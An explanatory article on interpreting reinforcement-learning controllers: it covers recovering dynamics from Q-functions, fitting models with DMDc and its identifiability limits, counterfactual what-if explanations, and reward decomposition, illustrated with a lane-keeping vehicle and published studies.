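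Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, works with one transition at a time. Subtracting the immediate cost from Q(x, u) leaves the future cost of the next state, so the next state must be one with that future cost. For the lane vehicle at x = 1 with no correction, this leaves 3 - 1 = 2, but both 1 m and -1 m have a future cost of 2. Adamczyk suggests narrowing down the candidates by assuming that the state moves only a short way in one step. This assumption would give the right answer here, but it comes from outside the Q-function.

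Adamczyk also shows that errors in the Q-function distort the estimate of the next state most where future cost changes slowly with the state. If the remainder is too high by 0.02, a true next offset of 1 m is estimated as 1.005 m, but a true next offset of zero is estimated as 0.1 m. A good controller spends most of its time near zero, where this error is largest.

Knowing part of the dynamics greatly narrows the possibilities. If the state consists of a position and a velocity, kinematics usually determines the next position, which fixes one row of A and B. This rules out every rotation and leaves one reflection, so only two candidates remain for the velocity.

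Another remedy is to learn a second Q-function for a different goal. Suppose the lane vehicle also learns to drive 1 m to one side of the centre line, at x = 1. If it starts there and does not steer, it stays there, and its total cost is zero. Under the alternative dynamics (-1, -1), it would jump to x = -1, 2 m from its target, at a future cost of 2 × 2² = 8. Only the true dynamics are therefore consistent with both Q-functions. If recorded states are available, fitting A and B to them directly, as DMDc does, is simpler.

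### Explainable Q-learning

Perrusquía and colleagues argue that most existing approaches imitate a controller to recover its hidden reward function, and that this does not show what the controller learned from interacting with the system. Their explainable Q-learning algorithm, XQL, is for a special class of discrete-time linear systems, though they expect it can be extended to other controllers learned from data. They tested it in simulations of several autonomous platforms.

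The wet-road controller supports the argument behind XQL that learning well depends on inferring the transitions well. The response to steering that it learned is wrong for a dry road, where the controller would steer too strongly, with a gain of 0.59 instead of the optimal 0.5.

The argument does not hold in general, though. The lane controller steers perfectly, even though its Q-function fits a vehicle that jumps from side to side just as well as the real one. Q-learning did not require distinguishing between the two. "The transitions that the controller has inferred" may therefore not refer to a single set of transitions, unless the method adds recorded states or restricts the class of systems enough to remove the ambiguity.

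A correct gain does not guarantee a correct Q-function. If the training software doubles every cost, M becomes [6, 4; 4, 8] and the gain is still 0.5. Subtracting the original weights leaves [5, 4; 4, 6]. No dynamics could have produced this matrix, because Pa² = 5 and Pb² = 6 would require (Pab)² to be 30, but it is 16. More generally, the remainder's rank can't exceed the number of states. An engineer who knows the cost weights can check this without fitting a model, and a failure means that either the weights or M is wrong. If the weights are unknown, recovering them is a separate problem.

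Something like the argument for XQL does hold for agents that can pursue many different goals, including long sequences of subgoals, in fully observed environments with a finite number of states. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the actions of a sufficiently competent agent of this kind determine the environment's transition probabilities to within a bound, which tightens as the agent handles longer sequences. If an agent pursues only immediate outcomes, even perfect behavior reveals nothing about the transitions. A lane-keeping controller looks ahead, but it has only one goal, so the theorem does not cover it. Richens and colleagues also note that their proof shows the information is present in the agent's behavior, but does not show that the agent uses it to plan.

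### When a neural network replaces the matrix

Most learned controllers for drones and cars are for systems with nonlinear dynamics, so they use a neural network in place of the matrix M. The network has no fixed blocks to read and gives no formula for the gain. Bradtke's convergence proof also no longer applies, because it requires the learned function to have exactly the same form as the true Q-function.

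An engineer can still sample the network's Q-values around one state and fit a quadratic to them. The fit gives a local version of M, including a local gain, but the values may be quite different a short distance away. Taking second derivatives of the network is less reliable because many networks use units that make the output piecewise linear, so these derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

Checking whether the Q-function is right is also harder. The obvious check is the Bellman error, the difference between the two sides of Bellman's equation. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that this error can be small while the Q-values are far off. If every Q-value is 100 too high and the discount factor is 0.99, the right-hand side of the equation is 99 too high, and the Bellman error is only 1. The controller would still choose the right actions, since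 the excess is the same for all of them, but any explanation that quoted the expected cost would be off by 100.

If the records lack even one situation that the controller would go on to reach, infinitely many wrong Q-functions satisfy Bellman's equation exactly on those records. Fujimoto and colleagues found this problem in standard benchmarks as well as in constructed examples. Networks trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had lower Bellman errors than networks trained by an older iterative method, but estimated future reward less accurately. A better check is to run the controller from a range of states and compare the total reward with the Q-function's prediction.

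Researchers can sometimes recover dynamics from a neural Q-function. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) use a procedure they call P-learning, which keeps the Q-function fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the dynamics until Bellman's equation holds. They applied it to a controller for Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, that had learned to bring its fingertip to four different positions. The Q-values were only roughly right, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted dynamics was 0.00012. The extracted model was good enough to plan movements with a target velocity, although the controller had trained only on positions.

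This is better than the algebra of M suggests, probably in large part because the goals varied. Letcher and colleagues prove that in finite environments without randomness, a single goal is enough for almost every choice of reward. The exceptions are symmetric cases, such as a maze with two squares equally far from the exit. The lane vehicle's quadratic cost has the same kind of symmetry. The researchers also show that when transitions are random, one goal can be insufficient even with the Q-values of every possible controller at every discount factor.

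Letcher and colleagues also extracted dynamics from two controllers for MountainCar, a simulated car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. One was trained on target positions and the other on target velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. The researchers take this as a sign that controllers trained for very different goals can encode similar models. But the two models also shared most of their errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is accurate.

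P-learning requires the reward function and a controller that learned Q-values, so it can't be used on the PPO-trained drone controller discussed earlier. It could be applied to a lane-keeping controller that had learned Q-values, but with a single symmetric goal, it could produce a model in which the vehicle jumps from side to side.

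## Adding a fitted model to answer what-if questions

An operator who asks "what if it had steered harder?" wants to know where the vehicle would have gone. The operator can't get this from the Q-function matrix M, which gives the cost of the next state but not the state itself. To predict the state, an engineer can fit a model of the dynamics to recorded transitions.

In their case study, Zou and colleagues fit this model using dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc), and the what-if explanations draw on both the model and the Q-learning algorithm. They ran simulations to observe the benefits and challenges of the method. They describe it as robust and say it needs no tuning of hyperparameters, the settings a user chooses before learning starts.

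In the earlier example, the lane vehicle is 1 m off-centre and commands -0.5 rather than -1. The Q-function shows only that -1 has the higher total cost. The fitted model adds that -1 would have brought the vehicle to the centre line at once, whereas -0.5 leaves it 0.5 m away. Together they show that the extra effort of the full correction would have added more to the total cost than removing the remaining offset would have saved. This answer holds only if the fitted model is accurate and the Q-function is for the same vehicle.

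### How DMDc fits the dynamics

An older method, dynamic mode decomposition (DMD), finds the matrix A that best maps each recorded state to the next one. If someone was acting on the system at the time, DMD mixes the effect of those actions into A. Proctor, Brunton and Kutz (2014), in *Dynamic mode decomposition with control*, add the actions to the fit. They had large systems in mind, such as a disease that spreads across many places during a vaccination campaign. The method has four steps:

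1. Write each recorded state, with the action taken there beneath it, as one column of a matrix Ω. Write the next states in the same order as the columns of a matrix Y.
2. Find the A and B for which [A B]Ω comes closest to Y. The least-squares answer is YΩ†, where Ω† is the pseudoinverse of Ω. To compute it, a singular value decomposition splits Ω into independent patterns and ranks them by strength. The user keeps the strongest p patterns and drops the rest as noise.
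3. If the state has very many components, decompose Y in the same way, keep its r strongest patterns, and rewrite A and B in terms of those.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the reduced A. Each belongs to a pattern, called a dynamic mode, and shows whether that pattern would grow, fade or oscillate if nobody acted.

Two transitions are enough to fit the lane vehicle's model. In the first, the offset is 1, the action is -0.5 and the next offset is 0.5, so a - 0.5b = 0.5. In the second, the offset is 0.5, the action is 0 and the offset stays at 0.5, so 0.5a = 0.5. The solution is a = 1 and b = 1, which are the true values. The only eigenvalue is 1, so an uncorrected offset neither grows nor shrinks.

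Proctor and colleagues' first example shows why the model needs to include the actions. One component of a simulated system would grow by half at every step on its own, but a controller makes it halve instead. DMD uses only the measured states, so it would fit the halving and produce a stable model. Given the true B and four transitions, DMDc recovered the growth factor of 1.5. The second example used random inputs and 100 measurements of a system with only five underlying states. DMDc had to estimate B as well, and its model's frequency response was indistinguishable from the true one.

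### When the controller chose every action

Most logs come from ordinary operation and lack the exploration noise needed to separate a from b. Without that noise, the lane vehicle's records all reduce to the same equation, a - 0.5b = 0.5. The pseudoinverse returns the solution with the smallest sum of squares, a = 0.4 and b = -0.2, with no warning that other values fit the records equally well.

This model reproduces the log with zero error, but its what-if answers are wrong. For a vehicle at 1 m with a steering command of -1, the model predicts an offset of 0.6 m, but the vehicle would reach the centre line. With no steering, it predicts 0.4 m, but the vehicle would stay at 1 m. An operator who trusted these predictions would conclude that the steering works backwards and that the vehicle would return faster without it.

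The answer even depends on the units. If the log stores corrections in centimetres, the same procedure gives a of about 0.0002, and the predicted offset without steering falls from 0.4 m to 0.2 mm. A real vehicle's motion doesn't depend on the units, so refitting with rescaled actions is an easy way to expose the problem. Proctor and colleagues avoided it in their first example because they knew B. If they had used DMDc to estimate B from the same four transitions, the pseudoinverse would have given a growth factor of 0.25 instead of 1.5, making an unstable system look very stable.

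Van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, prove that noise-free records determine A and B if and only if Ω has rank n + m, where the state has n components and the action has m. The lane vehicle needs rank 2, but the log of its own undisturbed driving has only rank 1. *Data-Driven Output Feedback based Analysis and Control for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear System* (2026) points out that if B is already known, only the states have to vary enough.

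Training records from Q-learning usually pass this test. Records that determine every entry of M also determine A and B, because a log whose rank is too low to pass yields fewer independent equations than M has entries. Logs made after training, once the software has stopped exploring, are more likely to fail.

A controller learned from a log can work well even when the log cannot support what-if answers. Van Waarde and colleagues give an example of an unstable system with two state components and a log of two transitions. Infinitely many pairs of A and B fit the log, yet a single gain stabilises all of them. Finding the optimal gain, by contrast, requires essentially the same information as finding A and B.

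The same failure appears in more complicated models. In an experiment in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026), a model trained on data with no independent variation in the actions predicted well for the controller's usual actions but made large errors for others. Such data determine only the closed loop, A - BK. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) reports a similar result for Four Rooms, a small grid world. A model trained on 150 recordings of an expert ignored the action it was given and predicted whatever the expert would normally have done. With 300,000 recordings from the same source, it responded to actions almost perfectly. More data can therefore help if the expert occasionally does something different, but not if the action is always exactly -0.5x.

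### Varying the actions on purpose

The usual remedy is to add variation to the commands. For a controllable system, *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) gives a condition on the inputs that guarantees the required rank. Meeting this condition takes at least (m + 1)n + m steps, which is 3 for the lane vehicle and 41 for a system the size of Bradtke's flexible beam.

Estimating b takes a longer log when there is noise. Suppose gusts move the vehicle by about 10 cm per step and the engineer adds random corrections of about 5 cm. The standard error of b is roughly the size of the gusts divided by the product of the size of the added corrections and the square root of the number of steps. It is about 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 10,000. Gusts alone don't help to estimate b, because the offset still determines the command exactly.

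*Model-Free Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control for Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) adds such a signal while the controller is running and keeps updating a DMD-type model from the results. The added signal must not switch too quickly. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) shows that if random inputs of fixed size change at ever shorter intervals, their effects average out and the state follows the path of the average input. Collecting more samples alone does not fix this.

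Some logs already contain enough variation to separate a from b. The variation can come from two periods of driving with different gains, or from a steering limit, if the controller reaches it at large offsets and departs from -0.5x there.

Small variations are easy to lose in step 2 of DMDc. If the offsets are about 1 m and the added corrections about 2 cm, the pattern that carries the information about b is only 1.6% as strong as the main one. A user who drops every pattern below 2% of the main one's strength as noise again gets about a = 0.4 and b = -0.2.

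Zou and colleagues claim that their method needs no tuning. This is plausible for a system with only a few states, because a user can keep all the patterns and least squares then has no other settings. On a large system, someone has to choose how many patterns to keep (p and r). Someone also has to decide how much to vary the actions, and no fitting method can make up for a log in which the actions never varied.

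### Comparing the fitted model with the controller

DMDc models the system that produced the log, and the controller may have learned on a different one. Suppose the wet-road controller from earlier (b = 0.5) now drives on a dry road. To three decimals, the controller's P is 3.372, its gain is 0.593, and its M is [4.372, 1.686; 1.686, 2.843]. An engineer varies the actions on the dry road, runs DMDc on the records and gets a = b = 1.

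Watching the vehicle would not reveal the problem. The offset shrinks to 41% of its previous value at each step, so the vehicle settles faster than it would under the best controller. The total cost from a starting offset of 1 m is 2.04, only 2% above the optimum.

Comparing M with the fitted dynamics shows that what the controller learned about steering is wrong for this road. As derived earlier, M_uu should equal R + B'PB. With b = 1 that is 2 + 3.372 = 5.372, but the controller's M_uu is 2.843. M_xu should be 3.372 but is 1.686. M_xx, which depends on a but not on b, matches at 4.372, so the rest of what the controller learned is fine.

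In general, the engineer calculates P from M, puts it into the formula for M together with the cost weights and the fitted A and B, and compares the resulting blocks with those of the original M. If training used a discount factor, that factor multiplies every term that contains P. Running DMDc on the training records too helps to find the source of a mismatch. If those records also give b = 0.5, the controller learned its training road correctly and conditions have changed. If they give b = 1, either Q-learning went wrong or the engineer has the wrong cost weights.

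The check can raise a false alarm or give false reassurance. A perfect controller would fail it if tested against the bad fit a = 0.4 and b = -0.2, which predicts an M_uu of 2.08 instead of 4. How much a mismatch means also depends on the noise in the fit. If the standard error of b is 0.2, the gap between 1 and 0.5 is 2.5 standard errors, which justifies suspicion and probably a longer log. A match shows only that the controller's cost estimates are consistent with the fitted dynamics, since the vehicle that jumps from side to side has the same M.

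When the two differ, they can also lead to different answers to the same what-if question. The table compares four commands the wet-road controller could give at 1 m on the dry road. In each case the controller takes over again after the first step.

| First command | Next offset, fitted model | Total cost, fitted model | Total cost, Q-function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.04 | 4.37 |
| -0.5 | 0.5 | 2.01 | 3.40 |
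| -0.593 (chosen) | 0.407 | 2.04 | 3.37 |
| -1 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.84 |

The controller commanded -0.593 because that action has the lowest cost in its Q-function. According to the fitted model, a gentler correction would have been slightly better. The fitted model's costs played no part in the controller's choice, so it would be wrong to give them as its reasons. Zou and colleagues' pairing can explain both why the controller chose an action and whether another would have been better, as long as the explanation makes clear which part each number comes from.

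### Searching for a better sequence of actions

So far, the person asking has named the alternative action, but often they want to know what would have gone better. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out that what-if explanations for classifiers usually describe a small change in the input, such as a change to a loan application that would get it accepted. They argue that this definition doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning, where decisions come in sequence and depend on goals and plans.

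Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for changes to the actions instead. Given a recorded run, they want another run from the same starting state that earns a higher total reward with actions as close as possible to the original ones. They measure the distance as the sum over all steps of

|u - u'| / (|u| + δ),

where u is the recorded action, u' the alternative, and δ a small positive number that avoids division by zero. The measure is relative. With δ = 0.01, changing a correction from -0.5 to -0.4 adds about 0.2, but changing it from 0 to 0.1 adds 10. The search will therefore tend to leave alone any step at which the controller did almost nothing, even if doing nothing was the mistake.

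The problem as literally stated often has no solution, because no improving change is the smallest. For example, the wet-road controller would do slightly better on the dry road if it commanded -0.592 instead of -0.593, but an even smaller change would also be an improvement. In practice, Dong and colleagues maximise the reward minus λ times the distance, so the weight λ determines the size of the recommended change.

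One new controller is trained on a set of recordings, so each recording doesn't need its own search. The training method, TD3, trains a controller and two Q-functions together. The new controller starts each simulated run where a recorded one started, and receives the distance penalty at the last step. AIhub's *exploring counterfactuals in continuous action reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that a signal for the whole run may give too little feedback on individual steps in long tasks.

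In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, a controller doses insulin for a simulated diabetes patient for an hour and earns a reward of 12.8. The best alternative sequence of doses the method found earns 13.7, with an action distance of 1.13. It follows a rule that the patient gets 0.03 units whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The method can include such rules by fixing the actions in certain states and searching only over the actions in other states.

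Dong and colleagues also tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with continuous throttle commands. They generated ten alternatives for each test recording and counted a success if at least one earned a higher reward than the original. The method succeeded on 81% of recordings with one gravity setting and 82% with three. Adding a rule that set both throttles to zero at low sideways speeds reduced these success rates to 31% and 42%.

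For comparison, they reran the original controller, which improved on 61% and 50% of the recordings. A recording counted as improved if any of ten reruns earned a higher reward, and the simulator draws new random numbers for each run. If luck were the only difference between runs, at least one of ten reruns would beat the original 10 times out of 11. The method clearly does better than its baseline, but a higher reward in one alternative is poor evidence that the changed actions caused the increase.

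*Know your Trajectory* (2025) uses what-if runs to check whether a controller's path was good. The paper's own importance measure selected one run of Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, and every alternative to that run took longer. An older measure, based on differences in Q-values, selected another run, and several alternatives to it were shorter. The paper concludes that the controller followed the optimal path in the first run, but this goes too far because the test covered only the generated alternatives.

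People may also ask about a whole pattern of behavior. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to turn plain-language questions about a process controller into plots and text. For a controller that ran two pumps, it answered one question by comparing the recorded run with one that had the opposite control behavior.

A what-if run needs a rule for choosing the actions that follow the changed one. Suppose the lane vehicle's log contains the corrections -0.5, -0.25, -0.125 and so on, and an engineer changes the first to -1. If the later corrections stay as recorded, the vehicle reaches the centre line and then drifts half a metre past it. If the controller instead chooses them from the new offsets, the vehicle stays in the centre. Only the second run shows what would have happened with this controller on board, because the first replays a fixed list of commands.

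### Keeping the same gust

Suppose the vehicle is at 1 m, commands -0.5 and ends up at 0.7 m because a gust pushed it 0.2 m outwards. With the same gust, a command of -1 would have taken it to 0.2 m. A simulation with a new random gust instead shows where -1 typically takes the vehicle.

Drawing a new gust for each run also makes small differences hard to see. If gusts have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, a command of -0.6 will leave the vehicle further out than -0.5 in 36% of comparisons. With the same gust in both runs, the difference is always 0.1 m.

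To keep the gust, an engineer subtracts the model's prediction from the recorded next offset, treats the remainder as the gust, and adds it to the prediction for the new action. *WhatIf* (2026), on robotic manipulation, describes an earlier method of this type and notes that the method relies on a correct causal simulator. With a fitted model, an error in the dynamics becomes part of the estimated gust. If the engineer used b = 0.5, the model would predict 0.75 m for the recorded step, and the estimated gust would be -0.05 m. The answer for an action of -1 would then be 0.45 m instead of 0.2 m.

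In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train models to answer what-if questions directly. The model receives a record of what happened and predicts how a different action would have changed it under the same randomness. They found that such models are easier to learn than ordinary ones when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effect of the action. The lane vehicle on a windy day is an example, because nobody can forecast the gusts but the effect of steering is easy to predict.

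A log can also produce a wrong model if the controller had information that the log lacks. Suppose the vehicle has a wind sensor and cancels each gust w exactly, with u = -0.5x - w, but the log omits w. The next offset is x + u + w = 0.5x, whatever the wind. The wind makes the actions vary even at the same offset, so Ω has full rank, and the fit is perfect. But it gives a = 0.5 and b = 0, as though steering had no effect. *WhatIf* describes this problem in general terms, showing that the apparent effect of a controller's actions can differ from the real one when the controller sees something the log omits.

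The simplest remedy is to log the wind sensor. If that isn't possible, the engineer can add random corrections, record them separately, and measure how the next offset responds to those alone. The response is 1, the true value of b, because the added corrections are independent of the wind. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar setup, with a designed excitation signal recorded alongside the commands and noisy measurements.

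*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) warns more broadly that feedback biases the fitted model by correlating the commands with unmeasured noise. This doesn't happen if the log holds the full state and each gust is independent of everything before it. The controller then chooses its command before the gust arrives, and with enough varied data least squares converges to the right answer. Gusts that last for several steps, or errors in the measured offset, do bias the model.

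### Nonlinear systems

A fit can pass all these tests and still fail outside the range of its data. Suppose the tyres slip so that no correction can move the vehicle by more than 0.3 m, but the log contains only smaller corrections. DMDc finds a = b = 1 with zero error. For a correction of -1 from an offset of 1 m, it predicts that the vehicle will reach the centre line, but the real vehicle would stop at 0.7 m. A what-if answer should therefore come with the range of states and actions in the data used to fit the model.

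DMDc can work well on some nonlinear systems. *Feedback control of vortex shedding using data-driven modelling* (2026) uses it for the swirling flow behind an obstacle and assumes that a small number of patterns account for most of the motion. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) reviews the theory behind fitting linear models to nonlinear systems. Koopman's idea is to track functions of the state as well as the state itself, because the evolution becomes linear in a large enough set of functions.

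However, the set of functions may have to be infinite. If the lane vehicle followed x_next = x - 0.1x³ + u, adding x³ to the fit would give perfect one-step predictions. Predicting two steps with a linear model also requires the next value of x³, which involves powers up to x⁹ and products with u. A model that uses any finite list of functions is then an approximation, and someone has to choose which functions to include.

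Another option is to fit a nonlinear model that people can still inspect. *Interpretable and Efficient Data-driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems* (2024) does this for reinforcement learning on two fluid-flow problems. Its model simulates runs quickly, which reduces the need to experiment on the system itself, and gives a readable low-dimensional description of the flow.

Foot contacts make a walking robot's dynamics especially hard to model. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026) avoids the problem by modelling the robot and its trained controller together. The researchers gave the controller commands from across its permitted range and recorded how the robot responded, keeping the runs in which it stumbled or slipped. Such a model can predict what the robot would have done if an operator had given it a different command, but not what would have happened if the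 controller had moved a leg differently.

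## Explaining an action by what the controller expects

At an offset of 1 m, the lane vehicle's Q-function gives a total cost of 2 for correcting by half a metre and 3 for correcting by a full metre. These totals tell a passenger little about why the vehicle didn't correct fully. Their parts tell more:

| Correction | Present offset | Present effort | Later costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
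| -0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| -1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Correcting by a full metre instead of half would reduce later costs by 0.5 but increase the effort now by 1.5. The present offset makes up half of the chosen action's total but does not affect the choice, because it is the same in every row.

The later costs still mix offset and effort. Starting from 1 m, the best controller accumulates offset costs of 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ... = 4/3 and effort costs of 2/3. The Q-function is therefore the sum of

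Q_offset(x, u) = x² + (4/3)(x + u)² and

Q_effort(x, u) = 2u² + (2/3)(x + u)².

At 1 m, not steering gives 7/3 for offset and 2/3 for effort, while the half-metre correction gives 4/3 and 2/3. The effort is the same because waiting only postpones the same corrections by one step. The vehicle therefore saves no effort by waiting, though the first table could give the impression that it does.

### One Q-function for each type of reward

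Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed this kind of split as a way to explain controllers. Many reward functions are already sums of meaningful terms, such as progress, fuel and collisions, but the training software usually adds them up before the learner receives them. In reward decomposition, the software passes them on separately and the learner keeps one Q-function per type. After each recorded step, it does two things:

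1. It adds up the Q-functions in the next state and finds the action with the best total.
2. It moves each Q-function towards the observed reward of its own type plus its own discounted value for that action.

The parts describe a single controller only if every type uses the same next action. In an older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), each type uses whichever next action is best for that type alone. For the lane vehicle, the offset part would then be calculated as if the vehicle cancels any remaining offset at the next step, and the effort part as if it never steers again. No single controller can do both. The sum of the two parts is x² + (x + u)² + 2u², which is lowest at u = -x/3. The predicted total cost from 1 m is then 1.67, but a vehicle with this gain accumulates 2.2.

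Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the tabular version of their method converges to the correct parts for the best controller. They compared a neural version with HRA in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. Their method learned the best route, and its parts were almost exactly right. The HRA controller got stuck directly below the treasure, repeatedly moving into a wall. The reason was visible in its Q-functions, which predicted both the treasure and some gold for every action that didn't end the run, even though no route from there would collect both.

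A reward with ten terms gives ten differences between any two actions, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a shorter explanation. Suppose swerving is better for a drone than flying straight by 5 points for collisions, 3 for progress and 1 for smoothness, but worse by 4 for energy and 2 for noise. The smallest set of advantages that outweighs the total disadvantage of 6 is collisions and progress, which add up to 8, so the explanation leaves out smoothness. To show that both advantages are necessary, it also includes the fewest disadvantages that outweigh what is left when the smaller advantage, progress, is removed. That leaves 5 points, and energy alone is worth only 4, so the explanation must include both energy and noise.

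In the Lunar Lander simulation, splitting the expected reward into its terms showed that shaping rewards determined almost all decisions. Designers add these to guide learning, for example by rewarding lower speed or a shorter distance to the landing pad. The crash penalty hardly affected the choice of action, even close to the ground. The controller may still have learned to avoid crashes through the shaping rewards, since slowing down also prevents crashes. The explanation depends on which reward terms the designer wrote, so a designer who had used only the crash penalty would have got a different explanation for the same landing.

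The split also exposed a training error that would have been very hard to notice in a single total. Some HRA estimates for penalties were large and positive, even though a penalty can only subtract. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimisation algorithm, which produced small positive values early on that later updates amplified.

If the reward exists only as one block of code, someone has to split it into components first. *TalkToAgent* uses a language model for this, which returns a function with separate components and a short name for each. An engineer can check that the components add up to the original reward on recorded steps, but this check won't catch a misleading name.

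### How much each type affects the action

Vehicles and drones choose from a continuous range of actions, so there is often no obvious alternative to compare the chosen action with. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) measure how far the best action would move if one type of reward were removed. They call this distance the type's influence. For the lane vehicle at 1 m, the best action would be not to steer if offset were not penalized, and to correct fully if effort were not penalized. Either change moves the action by 0.5, so offset and effort have equal influence.

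Finding a new best controller for every omitted type takes a lot of computation, so MacGlashan and colleagues use approximations. The first changes only the present action and leaves later ones to the existing controller. This can change the result. Without Q_offset, only Q_effort remains for the vehicle to minimize. It is lowest at u = -0.25, so the influence of offset falls to 0.25. Some steering is still best because the existing controller would correct the offset later anyway, with more effort.

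Learning several Q-functions is also harder than learning one. On eight simulated control tasks, a straightforward version scored significantly worse than the same learning method without the split. After two changes to the training, it scored slightly better overall.

Recent driving systems contain estimates of this kind, though not necessarily for explanation. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) describes a controller whose critic, the network that estimates future reward, has eight channels that add up to the expected total. The developers separated them because rare events such as collisions and continuous measures of driving quality were hard to learn as a single number.

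Two features of this system limit what the channels can explain. First, part of the reward is a product of six scores for qualities such as comfort and lane-keeping. If two scores are 0.5 and the others are 1, the product is 0.25, and raising either low score to 1 would increase the product only to 0.5. The loss of 0.75 can be divided between the two scores in more than one way, so the channels reflect a rule that the designers chose. Second, the critic belongs to a teacher that receives the exact positions of other road users. The camera-based controller learns from the teacher's trajectories and drives without the critic, so the channels explain the car's behavior only to the extent that the controller imitates the teacher.

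The teacher can also search for a better action while driving. It simulates its usual action and several alternatives for a few steps, then adds the critic's estimate of later reward to each simulated reward. Because both the simulation and the critic are approximate, it switches only if the best alternative's expected reward exceeds that of the usual action by a fixed margin. The teacher may therefore reject an action with a higher expected reward because the difference is too small.

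### Adding the split after training

Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) obtain a similar split in *CrystalBox* without changing the controller. They study controllers for computer networks, including one that chooses the quality of each piece of a streamed video. Its reward combines picture quality, changes in quality and stalling. They run the trained controller on recorded network conditions, measure how much reward of each type follows each action, and train a separate network to predict these amounts. Some runs begin with an exploratory action so that the predictor also learns about actions the controller would not choose.

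In one example, the streaming controller chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another that looked almost the same. LIME listed similar inputs as important in both. CrystalBox predicted that high quality would lead to stalling in the first situation but not in the second, which explains why the controller chose differently.

Patel and colleagues tested CrystalBox's predictor on recordings it had not seen, for video streaming and for a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data. It predicted all three types of reward in each task more accurately than two methods that simulate possible futures from sampled recordings. Each prediction took less than 10 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 250 for the simulations, so operators could use the predictor for live warnings. In the streaming test, it caught most of the long stalls with few false alarms, while the simulations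 missed them all. The simulations caught more of the large changes in quality, but with more false alarms.

The split also helped to choose reward weights. With a weight of 100 on stalling, the controller often lowered the picture quality even when the connection seemed good, and CrystalBox identified the stalling penalty as the main reason. With weights of 25 and 10, there were fewer such drops, and stalling was less often the reason.

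CrystalBox's predictor learns from what happened in the runs, not from any estimate inside the controller, although Patel and colleagues describe their explanations as a view of the future from the controller's perspective. Actual outcomes and the controller's estimates can differ a lot. If the controller that learned on the wet road drives on a dry one, the total costs from 1 m are 1.20 for offset and 0.84 for effort, while the controller's own Q-function, split in the same way, gives 1.98 and 1.39. CrystalBox would learn the dry-road numbers, which are the right ones for a warning system but did not determine the controller's choice.

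### Reward decomposition in air traffic control

Reward decomposition suits air traffic control because a controller has to balance safety against detours. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a Q-learning network to guide one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. Their reward is a sum of readable terms: -200 for entering the zone, -50 for touching the edge of the map, -2 for a step away from the target, and up to 200 for arriving.

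Mehmeti and colleagues list reward decomposition among their evaluation methods, but they report no separate Q-values or reward totals. They also name reward decomposition as planned work. Their results are a flight path that avoids the zone and a saliency analysis of the inputs. The study therefore shows that the reward can be split, but not that splitting it helps anyone understand the aircraft.

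Such a split would be easy to read because entering the zone ends the run, so the aircraft can receive the penalty only once. Without discounting, a value of -20 for the no-fly part would mean that the network predicts a 10% chance of entering the zone after that turn. An air traffic controller could compare this prediction with the actual rate in simulation.

In *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hermans (2021) trained a decomposed network for conflicts between two aircraft, with separate parts for losing safe separation, issuing commands and deviating from the flight path. Hermans concluded that the split let the designer examine in more detail what the network had learned. This does not establish whether the split would also make air traffic controllers more willing to accept the network's advice.

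### Can expected states be recovered from Q-values?

Another way to split a total is by time. For the lane vehicle, the half-metre correction spreads its penalty over many steps, whereas correcting fully brings a penalty of 3 now and none later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) trains networks to predict the reward at each future step. These predictions show when the controller expects penalties, but not where it expects the vehicle to be.

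Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, want explanations to include the states the controller expects to reach, and argue that nobody can recover these from Q-values after training. In their example, action 0 leads from the start to state 1 and action 1 leads to state 2, with no reward for either. In state 1, action 0 earns 2 and action 1 earns 1. In state 2, these rewards are swapped. The best total from the start is 2 by either route, so nobody can tell from this value which route the controller expects to take. They conclude that such explanations are impossible after training whenever a problem has more than one best controller.

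The example shows only that the value 2 is ambiguous on its own. An engineer usually has the whole Q-table and knows which action needs explaining. If it is action 0, and the engineer knows that this leads to state 1, the table shows that action 0 is better there as well, so the expected route is clear. The route would be ambiguous again if two actions were tied in a later state. The engineer could then use the software's tie-breaking rule to work out what the controller will do, but not which of the tied routes contributed to its Q-values during training.

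The problem can remain even when there is only one best controller. The lane vehicle has only one, so the theorem does not apply to it, but its Q-function also fits the vehicle that jumps from side to side. The Q-function therefore doesn't determine whether the controller expects 0.5 m or -0.5 m next.

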